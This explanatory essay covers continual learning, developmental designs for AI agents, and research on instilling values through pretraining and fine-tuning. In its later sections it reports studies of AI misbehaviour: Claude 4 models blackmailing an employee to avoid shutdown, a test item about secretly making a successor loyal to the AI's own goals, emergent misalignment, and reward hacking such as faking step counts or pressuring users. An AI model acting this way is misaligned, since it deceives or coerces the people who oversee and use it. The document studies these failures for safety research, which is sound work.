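Javed also thinks developers can't simply add the method to an existing language model, because a network has to learn its learning rates along with its knowledge from the start. He told Sequoia Capital that results would almost certainly get worse before they got better, and that large laboratories can't accept a temporary decline. Some companies already do a limited form of continual learning. Cursor, which makes programming tools, updates its code-completion model with large batches of data from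 many users. Training on batches avoids the damage caused by training on single examples, but it doesn't let an individual user teach the model something specific.

Oak Lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts, about as much as a human brain uses. Javed says this is impossible with current technology, since the memory alone would probably need more. Sutton reasons that if computing per watt doubles every 18 months, it will improve about a hundredfold in ten years, so building a 2,000-watt version today would be enough to reach the goal by then. The assumption is doubtful, because part of the recent growth in computing came from adding chips, which doesn't reduce the power each calculation takes.

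### Systems A, B and M

Dupoux and colleagues start with the example of a toddler with a new toy. The child may bang it about, watch another child use it, follow a parent's instructions, or pause and imagine what it could do. Nobody has to schedule these activities, whereas a language model's developers plan each phase of its training and choose the data.

Their design divides learning between two systems. System A learns by observing, for instance by predicting what comes next in a video. It handles large amounts of data well, but it can't choose what to observe and has trouble distinguishing causes from coincidences. System B learns by acting, usually through reinforcement learning. It can discover new solutions, but it needs a huge number of attempts and a well-defined reward.

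Each system can make up for some of the other's weaknesses. System A can give System B a compact description of the situation, predictions of what an action would do, and a reward for exploring. System B can collect more informative data for System A by turning the head or picking up an object. Engineers have already combined the two kinds of learning in game-playing programs, but they fixed in advance when each would operate.

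System M, for "meta-control", would take over that job. It receives a few summary signals rather than processing pictures or movements. These signals might include how uncertain System A is, whether someone is looking directly at the agent, or how much energy the body has left. Based on these, it opens and closes connections between the two systems, the senses, the muscles and a memory of past events. To imitate sleep, for example, it would disconnect the senses and muscles, replay experiences from memory, and let both systems learn from them.

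Dupoux and colleagues want System M's routing policy to stay fixed throughout the agent's life. They admit that this may seem extreme, since people pick up new ways of learning at school. They answer that a fixed controller can still direct attention to a teacher and pass the lesson on to Systems A and B. Its built-in triggers could also be simple. Babies' preference for faces, they note, comes down to a preference for a dark T shape on a white background.

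An outer search, modelled on evolution, would produce the starting state. If $\phi$ stands for the agent's "genes", the whole problem is

$$\min_{\phi}\ \mathcal{L}(A_0,\dots,A_K,\ B_0,\dots,B_K)$$

$$\text{where}\quad (A_0, B_0, M) = \mathrm{Init}(\phi), \qquad (A_{k+1}, B_{k+1}) = \mathrm{Update}(M, A_k, B_k, \mathrm{Env})$$

The genes determine all three systems at birth. During its life, the agent interacts with an environment, Env, and Systems A and B change over $K$ steps while M stays the same. The function $\mathcal{L}$ then scores the whole life (lower is better), and the search adjusts the genes for the next generation. The environments would gradually become more varied and less predictable, so that the three systems could evolve together.

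Dupoux and colleagues propose this design but report no experiments with it. They think fully autonomous learners with broad abilities are "probably decades away".

### Does the outer search satisfy Sutton?

The blueprint is consistent in principle with the bitter lesson, because people would supply only the scoring function and the environments. The search would have to find the learning rules, the order of experience and the controller.

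But people also designed the structure within which the search works. The split between observing and acting, the fixed controller and the kinds of signal it receives all come from research on humans and animals. If the split is a mistake, the search can optimize within it but can't remove it. In Oak, by contrast, all components keep learning, so an agent with a poor rule for when to explore could improve the rule during its life. An agent with a poor System M would have it for life, and only its descendants could do better.

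The amount of experience required is another obstacle. In the outer search, each complete life provides a single data point, and Dupoux and colleagues expect to need millions of them. A million simulated first years, at ten waking hours a day, would be 3.65 billion hours of experience, more than 7,000 times what Generalist had recorded for its robots by April 2026. Sutton hopes to raise one agent and copy it, but this search would have to simulate a huge number of childhoods before it produced an agent worth copying.

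All those lives would have to take place in simulators that run faster than real time, and Sutton would probably object most to this. He told Sequoia Capital that any simulation is "microscopic" compared with the world. A controller that evolved in small worlds might contain their peculiarities, and it couldn't unlearn them in a larger one. Simulation-trained walking robots show that varying the simulator can overcome this for a narrow skill, but teachers and playmates are much harder to simulate than friction.

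But Oak is open to a similar complaint. Sutton defended its self-made subtasks at MIT as "an insight into what our mental life is like", which is close to the reasoning he warns against in his essay. On the podcast TalkRL, one speaker argued that a system with memory can learn to plan, and learn how to learn, if it trains on many tasks and its architecture allows the necessary computation. The speaker cited language models as a demonstration. On that view, a designer doesn't need to program five steps from features to planning.

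Sutton can answer that his five steps contain no facts about the world and are therefore a meta-method. Dupoux and colleagues can say nearly the same about switching between observation and action. So the bitter lesson doesn't clearly favour either plan. It gives more reason to worry about System M, because M is fixed. But the test will be which design keeps improving as computation grows, and neither has run at a large enough scale to show this.

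### Why people have a childhood

Sutton dislikes the idea of a separate training phase and says that all learning is continual. The psychologist Alison Gopnik suggests why people nevertheless have something like one. In *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* (2020), she argues that a long, protected childhood gives people time to explore widely before they have to pursue goals efficiently. Because adults feed and guard them, children can risk trying things that don't work.

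A learner has more reason to explore when it is young, because it has more to discover and more time to benefit from each discovery. If trying something new means giving up 1 unit of reward for a 10 per cent chance of finding a method that yields an extra 0.1 units a day from then on, the expected gain is 0.01 units for each remaining day. The attempt is therefore worthwhile only if the learner has more than 100 days left. An agent that maximised long-term reward would explore most when it was new, so its designer wouldn't need to program a childhood, but it would still need someone to protect it from the consequences of its experiments.

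Gopnik's more recent work adds a third kind of intelligence, empowerment, according to UCTV's *Three Ages, Three Ways of Thinking*. Empowerment means finding parts of the world where one's actions make a difference, while keeping many actions available. *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026), a study Gopnik took part in, measured empowerment in Crafter, a game that resembles Minecraft. The study compared adults, children aged 8 to 12 and AI agents on how varied the situations they reached were, how new the events they observed were, and how much influence they had over the game.

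Novelty, variety and influence were all correlated with greater progress in both children and adults. In children, variety and influence were more closely related to progress than novelty was. In both people and AI agents, variety rose quickly and then levelled off, while influence kept growing. This fits Gopnik's idea that exploration comes first and control later. But adults also showed this pattern within a single game, so it doesn't depend on being a child. The children were also well past the age at which Gopnik thinks exploration is strongest. And correlations can't show that seeking variety caused the progress.

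Psychologists also disagree about whether younger children explore more. *Novelty and uncertainty differentially drive exploration across development* cites a series of studies in which children and adolescents explored more than adults and learned more about how their surroundings were organised. *Computational Approaches Reveal Developmental Shifts in Exploratory Play* describes conflicting evidence. In one set of experiments with a grid of hidden rewards, random exploration declined between the ages of four and nine. But in research on how children explore physical objects, older children explored more broadly and younger ones tended to repeat themselves.

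Gopnik (2026), in *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, uses three stories to describe AI: a golem, a pot of stone soup and a digital child. In a talk reported by the John Templeton Foundation, she rejected the golem, an artificial being that escapes its maker's control, as a picture of current systems. She preferred the soup, which travellers claim to make from stones although its flavour comes from what the villagers add. Language models similarly depend on what millions of people have written. Asked what would change her mind, she described a system that explores the real world by itself and revises its beliefs based on what it finds. Sutton wants to build such a system too, but he would let it learn in the real world from the start, while Gopnik's account of childhood suggests that somebody should look after it first.

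## Would a good upbringing give a machine good values?

Someone who raises a young machine might also hope to make it kind. Sutton's argument in "The Bitter Lesson" doesn't settle whether an upbringing could do this, because he predicted which methods will solve problems best, not what values the resulting systems will have.

### Skill and goals

More computation and better general methods help a reinforcement learning agent earn more reward, but someone still has to choose what to reward. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, gives an example in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025). AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, can get +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If a programmer swaps the signs, the same method trains it to lose expertly, and Sutton's lesson applies equally to both versions.

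Sutton's design for Oak has the same gap, since the agent plans in pursuit of reward but none of the five steps determines what the reward should be. In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", he and David Silver suggest that a neural network could build the reward from measurable signals, with guidance from the user. For someone who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken, then adjust the mixture if the user is dissatisfied. Byrnes quotes the paper in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) and objects that a capable agent could get more reward by attaching the step counter to a paint shaker, forcing the user to exercise, or pressuring the user into reporting satisfaction. His examples assume an agent that plans far ahead and can manipulate people, but even a weaker agent would need a well-chosen reward.

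*The reward problem*, a workshop paper, recommends using search to find the reward too: "We must apply the bitter lesson to reward design." Evolution found animals' rewards by a kind of search. But a search needs a standard for preferring one result to another, like the function that scores whole lives in Dupoux and colleagues' design. If the standard is success at a task, the search will find rewards that produce skill, but using kindness as the standard requires somebody who can tell real kindness from a good imitation.

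A system's goals may also differ from its reward. Byrnes points out that many people avoid addictive drugs because they don't want to become addicted, even though the drugs would be rewarding. A learner's goals therefore depend on its experience as well as its reward, so its upbringing may play a role.

### The detached lever

In *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008), the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that loving parents would not make an AI kind. The title comes from an old science-fiction series in which the heroes capture an alien ship that can pass through asteroids. Their captain pulls out the lever that controls this ability and takes it to his own ship, where it still works. In reality, the lever would be useless without the machinery it controlled.

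Yudkowsky thinks that people who want to raise an AI in a loving family overlook the machinery in a child's brain that responds to how parents behave. People miss this machinery because it is hidden and always present. Parents' behaviour is easy to see and differs between families, so it looks like the whole cause of a child's kindness.

Yudkowsky supports this with an argument from evolutionary biology. An animal that grows thick fur only in cold weather needs more genetic machinery than one with thick fur all year, because it must also detect cold and connect it to fur growth. Similarly, a child who responds to kindness by becoming kind must have inherited the machinery for this response. A lizard sent to college would learn nothing. He concludes that programming an AI to be kind unconditionally would be easier than programming it to become kind if its parents treat it well, and that anyone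 who can't do the easier job can't do the harder one.

Experience can affect a learner only through some mechanism in the learner, but the claim about which job is easier is more doubtful. The comparison with fur works because the genes have to specify the fur in either case, but sometimes the environment supplies most of the content. A child's genes contain no French vocabulary, and a rule for picking up words from other people can be much shorter than a dictionary. Kindness might be mostly built in, like fur, mostly learned, like French, or somewhere in between.

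Yudkowsky accepts that some information has to come from the environment, but he thinks the main difficulty is the structure that turns that information into the right response. He gives creole languages as an example. He says that children who grow up hearing a makeshift mixture of languages turn it into a language with real grammar, so their brains must do more than copy. Linguists dispute how much of that grammar the children contribute.

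Yudkowsky also imagines an AI that maximises the number of paperclips in the universe, and says a loving childhood would not change that. But this AI has a fixed goal from the start, whereas people who propose an upbringing usually mean a system whose goals have not yet formed. His better point is that such a system would still need some rule for turning experience into goals, and there is no reason to expect the rule to be a human one unless somebody makes it so.

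### Byrnes on social drives

Byrnes accepts Yudkowsky's argument and has tried to identify the missing machinery. In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, which he revised in 2026, he proposes that suitable innate social drives, combined with suitable life experience, would give an artificial general intelligence (AGI) good goals. He argues that experience alone would not be enough, and gives the examples of raising a rock as a family member and of people who raised wolves or chimpanzees that way, sometimes with violent results.

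His proposal rests on a theory of the brain that the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone explains in Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*. One part of the brain, which includes the cortex, starts with little useful knowledge and learns throughout life. The other part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely fixed by the genes and supplies the rewards. The difficulty is that people care about things like a colleague's respect, and no gene can contain the concept of a colleague. Byrnes thinks the brain gets round this by learning to predict its own innate reactions. With laughter, it might work like this:

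1. A fixed circuit makes a baby laugh when it detects a little danger but general safety, as when a parent tickles it.
2. A predictor, which Byrnes calls a Thought Assessor, receives signals from the learning part of the brain and tries to predict when the baby will laugh.
3. The predictor strengthens connections that improve its predictions and weakens the rest.
4. Years later, a joke activates some of the same connections, so the old reaction now responds to an idea that the genes never specified.

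Marblestone calls the theory "far from validated in its details". He cites a 2023 study that found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the regions that Byrnes thinks supply rewards. This suggests that evolution built a lot of detail into those regions, though the count doesn't show how many of the cell types serve social behaviour.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes considers giving an AGI two human social drives. "Sympathy Reward" would make it pleasant for the AGI to think that a friend is happy, and "Approval Reward" would make it pleasant to think that a friend feels good about the AGI. He would leave out other drives, such as enjoying an enemy's suffering. Neither drive is safe alone. A powerful machine with only Sympathy Reward might put everyone on a heroin drip, and one with only Approval Reward might brainwash people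 into admiring it. Byrnes hopes that Approval Reward can also lead to pride in being honest and helpful, as it does in some people. He doesn't know how to balance the drives, or whether good behaviour would last once the machine was far more powerful than anyone who might disapprove.

He gives upbringing a smaller role. An AGI that keeps learning will eventually adapt to the real world, much as grown children drop habits their parents taught them. As a first approximation, he would therefore ignore its childhood and concentrate on its drives. But he adds that culture and severe neglect affect how people turn out. He also notes that an AGI might do something irreversible, or rewrite its own code, before its early desires changed.

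Raising a machine in a human family would also be slow. Byrnes estimates that a brain-like program might run a thousand times faster than a person, and so get 20 years of experience in about a week. If it needed a hypothetical 5,000 hours of live conversation, its childhood would last about seven months. Developers could shorten this by having many copies talk to different people and merging what they learned. Byrnes would rather let the machine learn mostly from sped-up videos of people, perhaps with labels for the people it should admire. That would remove much of the human labour in Turing's plan, but also most of what defines an upbringing.

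### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's 2022 theory of human values puts more weight on learning. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a notice from CHAI, the institute where Turner worked, gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile triggers a reward, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to tell a joke. Repeated rewards of this kind build a "shard", an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations. On this view, a person's values are a collection of shards.

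Turner argued on his website, TurnTrout, that genes could not specify most values directly. He compared their position to that of a programmer who wants an AI to value trees. The trained network will contain some concept of a tree, but the programmer can't know where it will be or what form it will take, so can't write code that refers to it. Genes can connect a circuit to the nerve cells of the eye, which are in predictable places, and could therefore make a cute face rewarding. They can't do the same for thoughts about one's family or about death, because those concepts form during life. Zador's genomic bottleneck is a limit on how much information genes can hold, whereas Turner's argument would apply even if they could hold an unlimited amount.

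If Turner is right, fairly simple rewards and general learning must produce human values, and what a learner experiences matters a lot. In a 2023 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI safety, Pope gave another reason to imitate this process. He compared human values to a painting. A photograph reproduces the painting's appearance more exactly than a second painter can, but the painter's copy will also have brushstrokes and the smell of paint, even if nobody thought to ask for them. Nobody can list everything that matters in human values, so Pope thinks it is safer to copy the process that forms them than to specify the result.

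This sounds like a case for an artificial childhood, and the interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked why shard theorists weren't working on one. Pope answered that ordinary training already resembles human learning, with a lot of prediction and a little reinforcement learning. He thought most of the remaining differences were unimportant and some were desirable. For example, a person can reach a new moral philosophy through private thought, whereas a language model's parameters change only when its developers train it. Sutton's plan for continual learning would remove that safeguard.

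The answer weakens Pope's analogy. The analogy favors copying the whole process because nobody knows which parts matter, but Pope was willing to leave out the parts he judged unimportant. He may have judged correctly, but someone who took the painting example more seriously would copy more of childhood than he does.

### How much has to be built in?

Byrnes and the shard theorists agree that most knowledge in the cortex is learned and that innate rewards guide the learning. They disagree about how specific those rewards have to be. Turner ended his 2022 essay by asking why nearly all people care about others if genes can't detect thoughts about other people. Byrnes's predictors are a possible answer, but they work only if evolution also supplied the right social reactions for them to predict.

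Turner considered the possibility that genes locate the concept of a person by its usual place in the brain. He rejected it because people born blind organise their brains differently and still care about others. This is a good objection to a circuit with a fixed target, but not to a predictor that learns where the concept is. Turner has since raised his estimate of the chance that genes can reach several such concepts, from 3 per cent in 2022 to 30 per cent in October 2024. He did so because of gradient routing, a method that gives developers rough control over where a network stores what it learns.

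The psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected to shard theory on other grounds in *The heritability of human values* (2022), arguing from research on how genes contribute to differences between people. But genes could contribute to these differences without encoding any values, if they changed how strongly a person feels simple rewards. Heritability studies also compare people who all have human brains, so they can't show what would happen to a learner without one.

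In a reply to Miller's essay, one commenter guessed that innate human rewards would take thousands of lines of code, while everything an adult likes or wants would take millions or billions. If that is roughly right, programmers might be able to write the innate rewards even though they could never write an adult's values. The right short program can still be very hard to find. In AlphaZero, swapping two signs reverses the goal. Byrnes gives the example of a sensible-sounding penalty for lying that is really a penalty for getting caught, because the program can punish only the lies it detects.

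If good values require specific social drives, a machine raised kindly but without those drives might behave well only while it benefits from doing so. If simple rewards are enough, choosing the machine's training experience carefully could be most of what it takes to give it good values. Observing ordinary families can't easily show which is true, since every child has both human drives and some kind of upbringing.

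### Kindness learned from text

Language models complicate both sides of the argument. They don't have a child's hunger, fear or need for affection. But they are far from blank when developers start to shape their behaviour, because they have already learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

Viteri argued in *Nature < Nurture for AIs* that training data and procedure matter more to a capable AI's character than its hardware or architecture. In a discussion of his essay, a sceptic pointed out that an environment becomes training data only when someone decides how to turn events into errors or rewards. Another participant suggested next-token prediction, the usual rule for language models. But a model trained this way on a family's conversations would learn to produce the parents' lines as well as the child's, and cruel remarks as well as kind ones.

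Byrnes thinks language models imitate in a very different way from children. Training makes a model more likely to produce whatever word comes next in its training text. A child who watches someone skateboard doesn't automatically start skateboarding. Children imitate when they want to, and they are more likely to copy someone they admire than someone they despise. A language model doesn't have to want to imitate, so it can pick up considerate behaviour from text without social drives or loving parents.

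Yudkowsky's argument is therefore weaker against language models than against the systems he imagined in 2008. He expected programmers to have to build each human-like response deliberately, but a model learns many of them at once, good and bad, by learning to predict text. Byrnes himself counts a chatbot's apparent niceness as some evidence that it isn't secretly callous. Developers can also try to influence which responses a model learns by changing the training text or by including material about values from the start.

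Byrnes expects this source of kindness to matter less as reinforcement learning contributes more to what models can do. An agent like Oak, which would learn mainly from its own experience, would inherit little from human writing. Its designers would have to get its rewards right, and if Byrnes is correct, no upbringing could make up for a mistake in them.

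## Putting values into training from the start

A language model learns from the text its developers give it, so they could write an upbringing into that text. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this from the first token, an approach it calls model raising. It compares the usual practice of training models how to behave mostly after pretraining to "putting lipstick on a pig".

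### An upbringing in text

The plan has five elements. First-person framing would present all the training text as the experience of one continuing narrator, so *Moby-Dick* would come after the words "Today I'm reading Moby Dick". Lived experience would place facts within events, such as a kind grandfather teaching the narrator about forestry and talking about looking after the land. Social interaction would place the narrator in scripted conversations. In one sample text, the grandfather says, "If you're kind to others, they'll be kind to you", and the narrator agrees. A scaffolded order would start with simple definitions of honesty, move on to historical cases of corruption, and end with dilemmas in journalism, medicine and law. Early commitment means that all of this material would express the chosen values from the first token.

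An existing language model would do the rewriting. Aydin and colleagues accept that this teacher model would only have values added late in its training, but they argue that nobody would be trying to trick it while it worked. The student model would learn the same values along with its knowledge, and they expect this to make the two harder to separate.

They report no experiment, and it isn't clear that the narrator would work. The model would learn the grandfather's lines along with the narrator's, and a finished chatbot might not play the narrator at all. But there is some evidence that a model's behaviour depends on which character it plays. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), an account of safety training at Anthropic, reports that Claude Sonnet 4, given an opportunity to sabotage cancer research, behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other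 than Claude. Its good behaviour was partly tied to one character, which a single lifelong narrator is meant to prevent.

Drechsler and Plump's variant, Formal Raising (October 2026), would add a program that checks possible actions against a ranked list of ethical rules, both during training and when the system acts. The list ranks protecting life above telling the truth.

### Rewriting harmful web pages

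Researchers had tested parts of the idea before it had a name. In 2023, Tomasz Korbak and colleagues pretrained models of around 100 million parameters on text labelled with human preference scores. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports that these models produced less toxic text than models corrected afterwards by fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples).

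Maini and colleagues tried a more elaborate version with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They scored web pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and had a language model rewrite the moderately harmful ones to explain the dangers. In one rewritten page, a child asks about an old postcard of a lynching, and a parent explains what happened and why it was wrong. They turned the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why, then rewrote those conversations as articles with a moral lesson.

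The researchers also inserted a warning tag at random places in harmful training text. When the trained model generates text, a search procedure looks one token ahead and discards the half of the possible continuations most likely to lead to the tag.

Maini and colleagues then gave all the models the same kind of safety fine-tuning, after which few harmful requests succeeded with any of them. To test how well the good behaviour would last, they fine-tuned the models again on school mathematics problems unrelated to safety. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded after this second fine-tuning.

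| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, with warning tags and the search procedure | 8.4% |

The model that saw only the safest pages did worst, probably because it had never learned what a harmful request looks like. Adding refusals produced a larger drop than adding moral lessons, although Maini and colleagues credit the lessons most. They added the lessons last, when there was less left to improve, so the table doesn't show how well the lessons would work without the refusals.

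Maini and colleagues compare their method to the way children learn about violence and injustice in supervised places such as homes and classrooms. However, they mixed in all the material from the start of training, so their results concern what the model read and provide little evidence about the effect of the order in which it read it.

### Documents about well-behaved machines

Pretraining text also contains a lot about AI, much of it about machines that deceive or overthrow people. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, asked whether models learn from such text how an AI is supposed to behave. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of selected, higher-quality text in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training.

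The researchers trained one model on ordinary text and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. For two more models, they added machine-written news articles, research papers, stories and other documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. The added documents made up about 1 per cent of the training text.

The test had 4,174 questions, each offering a good and a bad action. In one, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own goals. On questions whose scenarios also appeared in the added documents, the ordinary model chose the bad action 45 per cent of the time. Removing discussion of AI from the training data lowered this to 31 per cent, and adding documents about good behaviour lowered it to 9 per cent. Adding documents about bad behaviour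 raised it to 51 per cent. On questions from a textbook that the added documents had not covered, documents about good behaviour lowered the rate from 40 to 6 per cent, while those about bad behaviour had no effect.

Much of the benefit remained after post-training. When the prompt described the model as helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good documents chose the bad action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. Further fine-tuning on about 730 million tokens of Python programming and multiple-choice questions changed the rates very little. The added documents lowered scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

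The documents and questions resembled each other closely, and choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well through a long task. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a harder test of the same documents. OpenAI trained a model about the size of its o4-mini on 340 million tokens of them, then trained it to reason about mathematics and code, with no safety training. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the model trained on good documents still did better than the one trained on bad documents, but by a smaller margin. In tests closer to real use, the difference mostly disappeared. When the models worked as agents, neither kind of document made a significant difference on average, and in most of the chat tests the bad documents helped about as much as the good ones. OpenAI suggests that both kinds may make AI misbehaviour a more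 prominent topic for the model, so it learns good behaviour faster in later training.

### Emergent misalignment

The main evidence that late-added values are shallow comes from fine-tuning experiments. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chatbots to write code with hidden security flaws. The chatbots then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, because training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces bad behaviour in general.

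Aydin and colleagues think this supports the lipstick comparison, because if a small set of bad examples can undo a chatbot's safety training, that training can't have changed the model very deeply. The same experiment is also a fair test of values learned early, and Tice and colleagues ran it by fine-tuning their models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless suggestions about extreme sports. All the models became broadly misaligned, and none of the pretraining collections gave consistent protection. After fine-tuning on financial advice, the model pretrained on good documents recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

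Emergent misalignment shows that a model's values are easy to change, but not that this is because they were trained in late. Tice and colleagues did not test first-person framing or a scaffolded order, so model raising might still do better. But its supporters can't cite emergent misalignment as a weakness that an early start is known to fix.

The effect may also help post-training, because a narrow set of good examples might make a model better in general, just as a narrow set of bad ones can make it worse. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports such a result from OpenAI. Reinforcement learning on realistic situations that called for beneficial behaviour improved scores on dozens of tests, including some in areas the training had not covered, and the improvement persisted under adversarial pressure.

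### Teaching values after pretraining

The most detailed evidence that developers can teach values late in training comes from Anthropic. In one of its tests, the AI learns from company emails that an employee who is about to shut it down is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes threatened to reveal the affair. Kutasov and colleagues first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar situations. Across three tests of this kind, the rate of bad behaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

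Training worked better still with examples in which a user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice based on its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the character it wants Claude to have. Three million tokens of this advice did as well as 85 million tokens of examples resembling the test, and produced better behaviour in a broader assessment. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude revised each answer to fit the constitution, the rate of bad behaviour rose from about 1 per cent to 19 per cent.

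They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs, after ordinary pretraining but before chat training. This reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. Some stories portrayed an AI with good mental health, for example one that sets boundaries or copes with criticism, and narrated the character's thoughts. In a separate experiment, models trained on constitution documents kept their advantage through reinforcement learning aimed at harmless behaviour.

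Anthropic's diagnosis partly matches that of Aydin and colleagues. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4 resorted to blackmail because its safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chats, so in an unfamiliar situation it fell back on expectations about AIs that it had learned in pretraining, probably in part from science fiction. They concluded that developers can correct those expectations without repeating pretraining. But they don't think their methods are enough to align a powerful model, or to prevent it from learning to cheat if its rewards encouraged cheating. That makes their success less relevant to an agent like Sutton's Oak, which would keep learning from rewards.

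Later training can also override values learned from documents. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) used models with up to about 110 billion parameters and an invented world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships. The researchers trained one model on 190 million tokens about AI dispatchers that follow a charter of fair rules regardless of cost, then on 8,192 assignments in which the charter and the cheapest choice agreed. When the two conflicted in the test, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. In another run, the researchers replaced 164 of these assignments with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter, and the figure fell to 13 per cent.

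The second model could still recite the charter and still claimed to prefer following rules to making a profit. A developer who only asked it about its values would not have noticed any change. The result also counts against the hope that knowledge and values learned together will be hard to separate. That evidence is limited, though, because the documents were introduced after pretraining and had no first-person narrator.

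In the first run, the practice assignments did not settle which motive the model should learn, so its earlier training documents could determine the motive. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) likewise found that models with identical fine-tuning adopted different values depending on the documents they had trained on beforehand. Early values therefore seem most useful for guiding behavior that later training leaves open. If the later rewards are badly chosen, they will probably override even carefully instilled early values.

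### Timing, content and amount

The claim behind model raising is about timing, but most of these experiments changed the content or amount of the training data. Maini and colleagues found that harmful requests succeeded about 8 per cent of the time when warning tags appeared in pretraining, and about 30 per cent when they appeared only in fine-tuning. This comparison mixes timing with content, because the second model had ordinary pretraining, apparently without the rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons.

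Tice and colleagues provide better evidence, because they added the same kinds of documents at different points. Their main models got about 5.5 billion tokens of these documents, spread throughout training. Other models got 500 million tokens, either during midtraining or in a short extra stage after it. The table shows how often models chose bad actions on questions that matched the documents, when the prompt called them an AI.

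| Documents added | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 41.0% |
| Good behaviour, throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% |
| Good behaviour, in midtraining | 6.0% | 20.2% |
| Good behaviour, after midtraining | 0.9% | 14.4% |
| Bad behaviour, throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% |
| Bad behaviour, in midtraining | 67.2% | 46.8% |
| Bad behaviour, after midtraining | 73.5% | 47.5% |

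After post-training, the good documents worked best in the model trained on them throughout. However, that model scored only two points better than the one trained on them at the very end, and it used eleven times as many tokens. The two models scored the same when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless. Post-training changed the effect of the early documents less, which fits equally well with the idea that early values last longer and the idea that more documents have a more lasting effect.

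The two late versions used the same amount of text, and the later one did better. Model raising predicts the opposite, though the documents made up half of the text in the final stage and only about 1 per cent of midtraining. Tice and colleagues trained one model of each kind, so small differences between rows may be chance.

Surprisingly, a model trained throughout on documents about badly behaved AIs behaved better after post-training than one with no added documents, while models given such documents late in training behaved worse. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for post-training to target, but they have no full explanation. Together with Maini and colleagues' results for the safest pages, this is a reason against removing all bad examples from a model's training data.

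### A sheltered start

Most parents shelter their children only temporarily, and one study tested something like this. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the same materials as Maini and colleagues to train models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. Some models got the rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons from the start. Others began with safe text only and got this material after 20 per cent of training, after 60 per cent, or never. Sam and colleagues note that people, too, often learn language and arithmetic before they learn about wars and tragedies.

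With ordinary text generation, models that started the safety material after 20 or 60 per cent of training usually resisted harmful requests best. Before any fine-tuning, the model that never got the material was the least safe. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the model that started at 20 per cent did best. But with the warning tags and the search procedure, which gave Maini and colleagues their lowest rate of harmful responses, it was usually best to start the material at the beginning of training. A model trained with the tags throughout has more chance to learn that they reliably mark harmful text. In a test with computer-optimised attacks, however, models with a delayed start resisted better even when they used the search procedure.

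This is the only result here that favours a childlike sequence, and it is limited. A later start also means less safety material. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that safety didn't simply rise with the amount, so timing probably matters too. But safety could also peak at an intermediate amount. To rule that out, they would have to spread the smaller amount of material across the whole of training. The sheltered phase also lasted for 20 per cent of training, or 120 billion tokens, which is about a thousand times as much language as a child hears by the age of 13.

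None of these experiments tested the sequence that Aydin and colleagues propose, from simple definitions of honesty to hard dilemmas. The small effects of easy-to-hard order on models' capabilities give little reason to expect a large effect on values, but values could be different. A test would need to train four models on the same moral lessons, one in the proposed order, one in reverse, one with the lessons shuffled throughout training, and one with them all at the end. Each model would then go through the same post-training and attempts to corrupt it. Tice and colleagues put the cost of training one of their models from scratch at about $35,000, so four would cost about $140,000.
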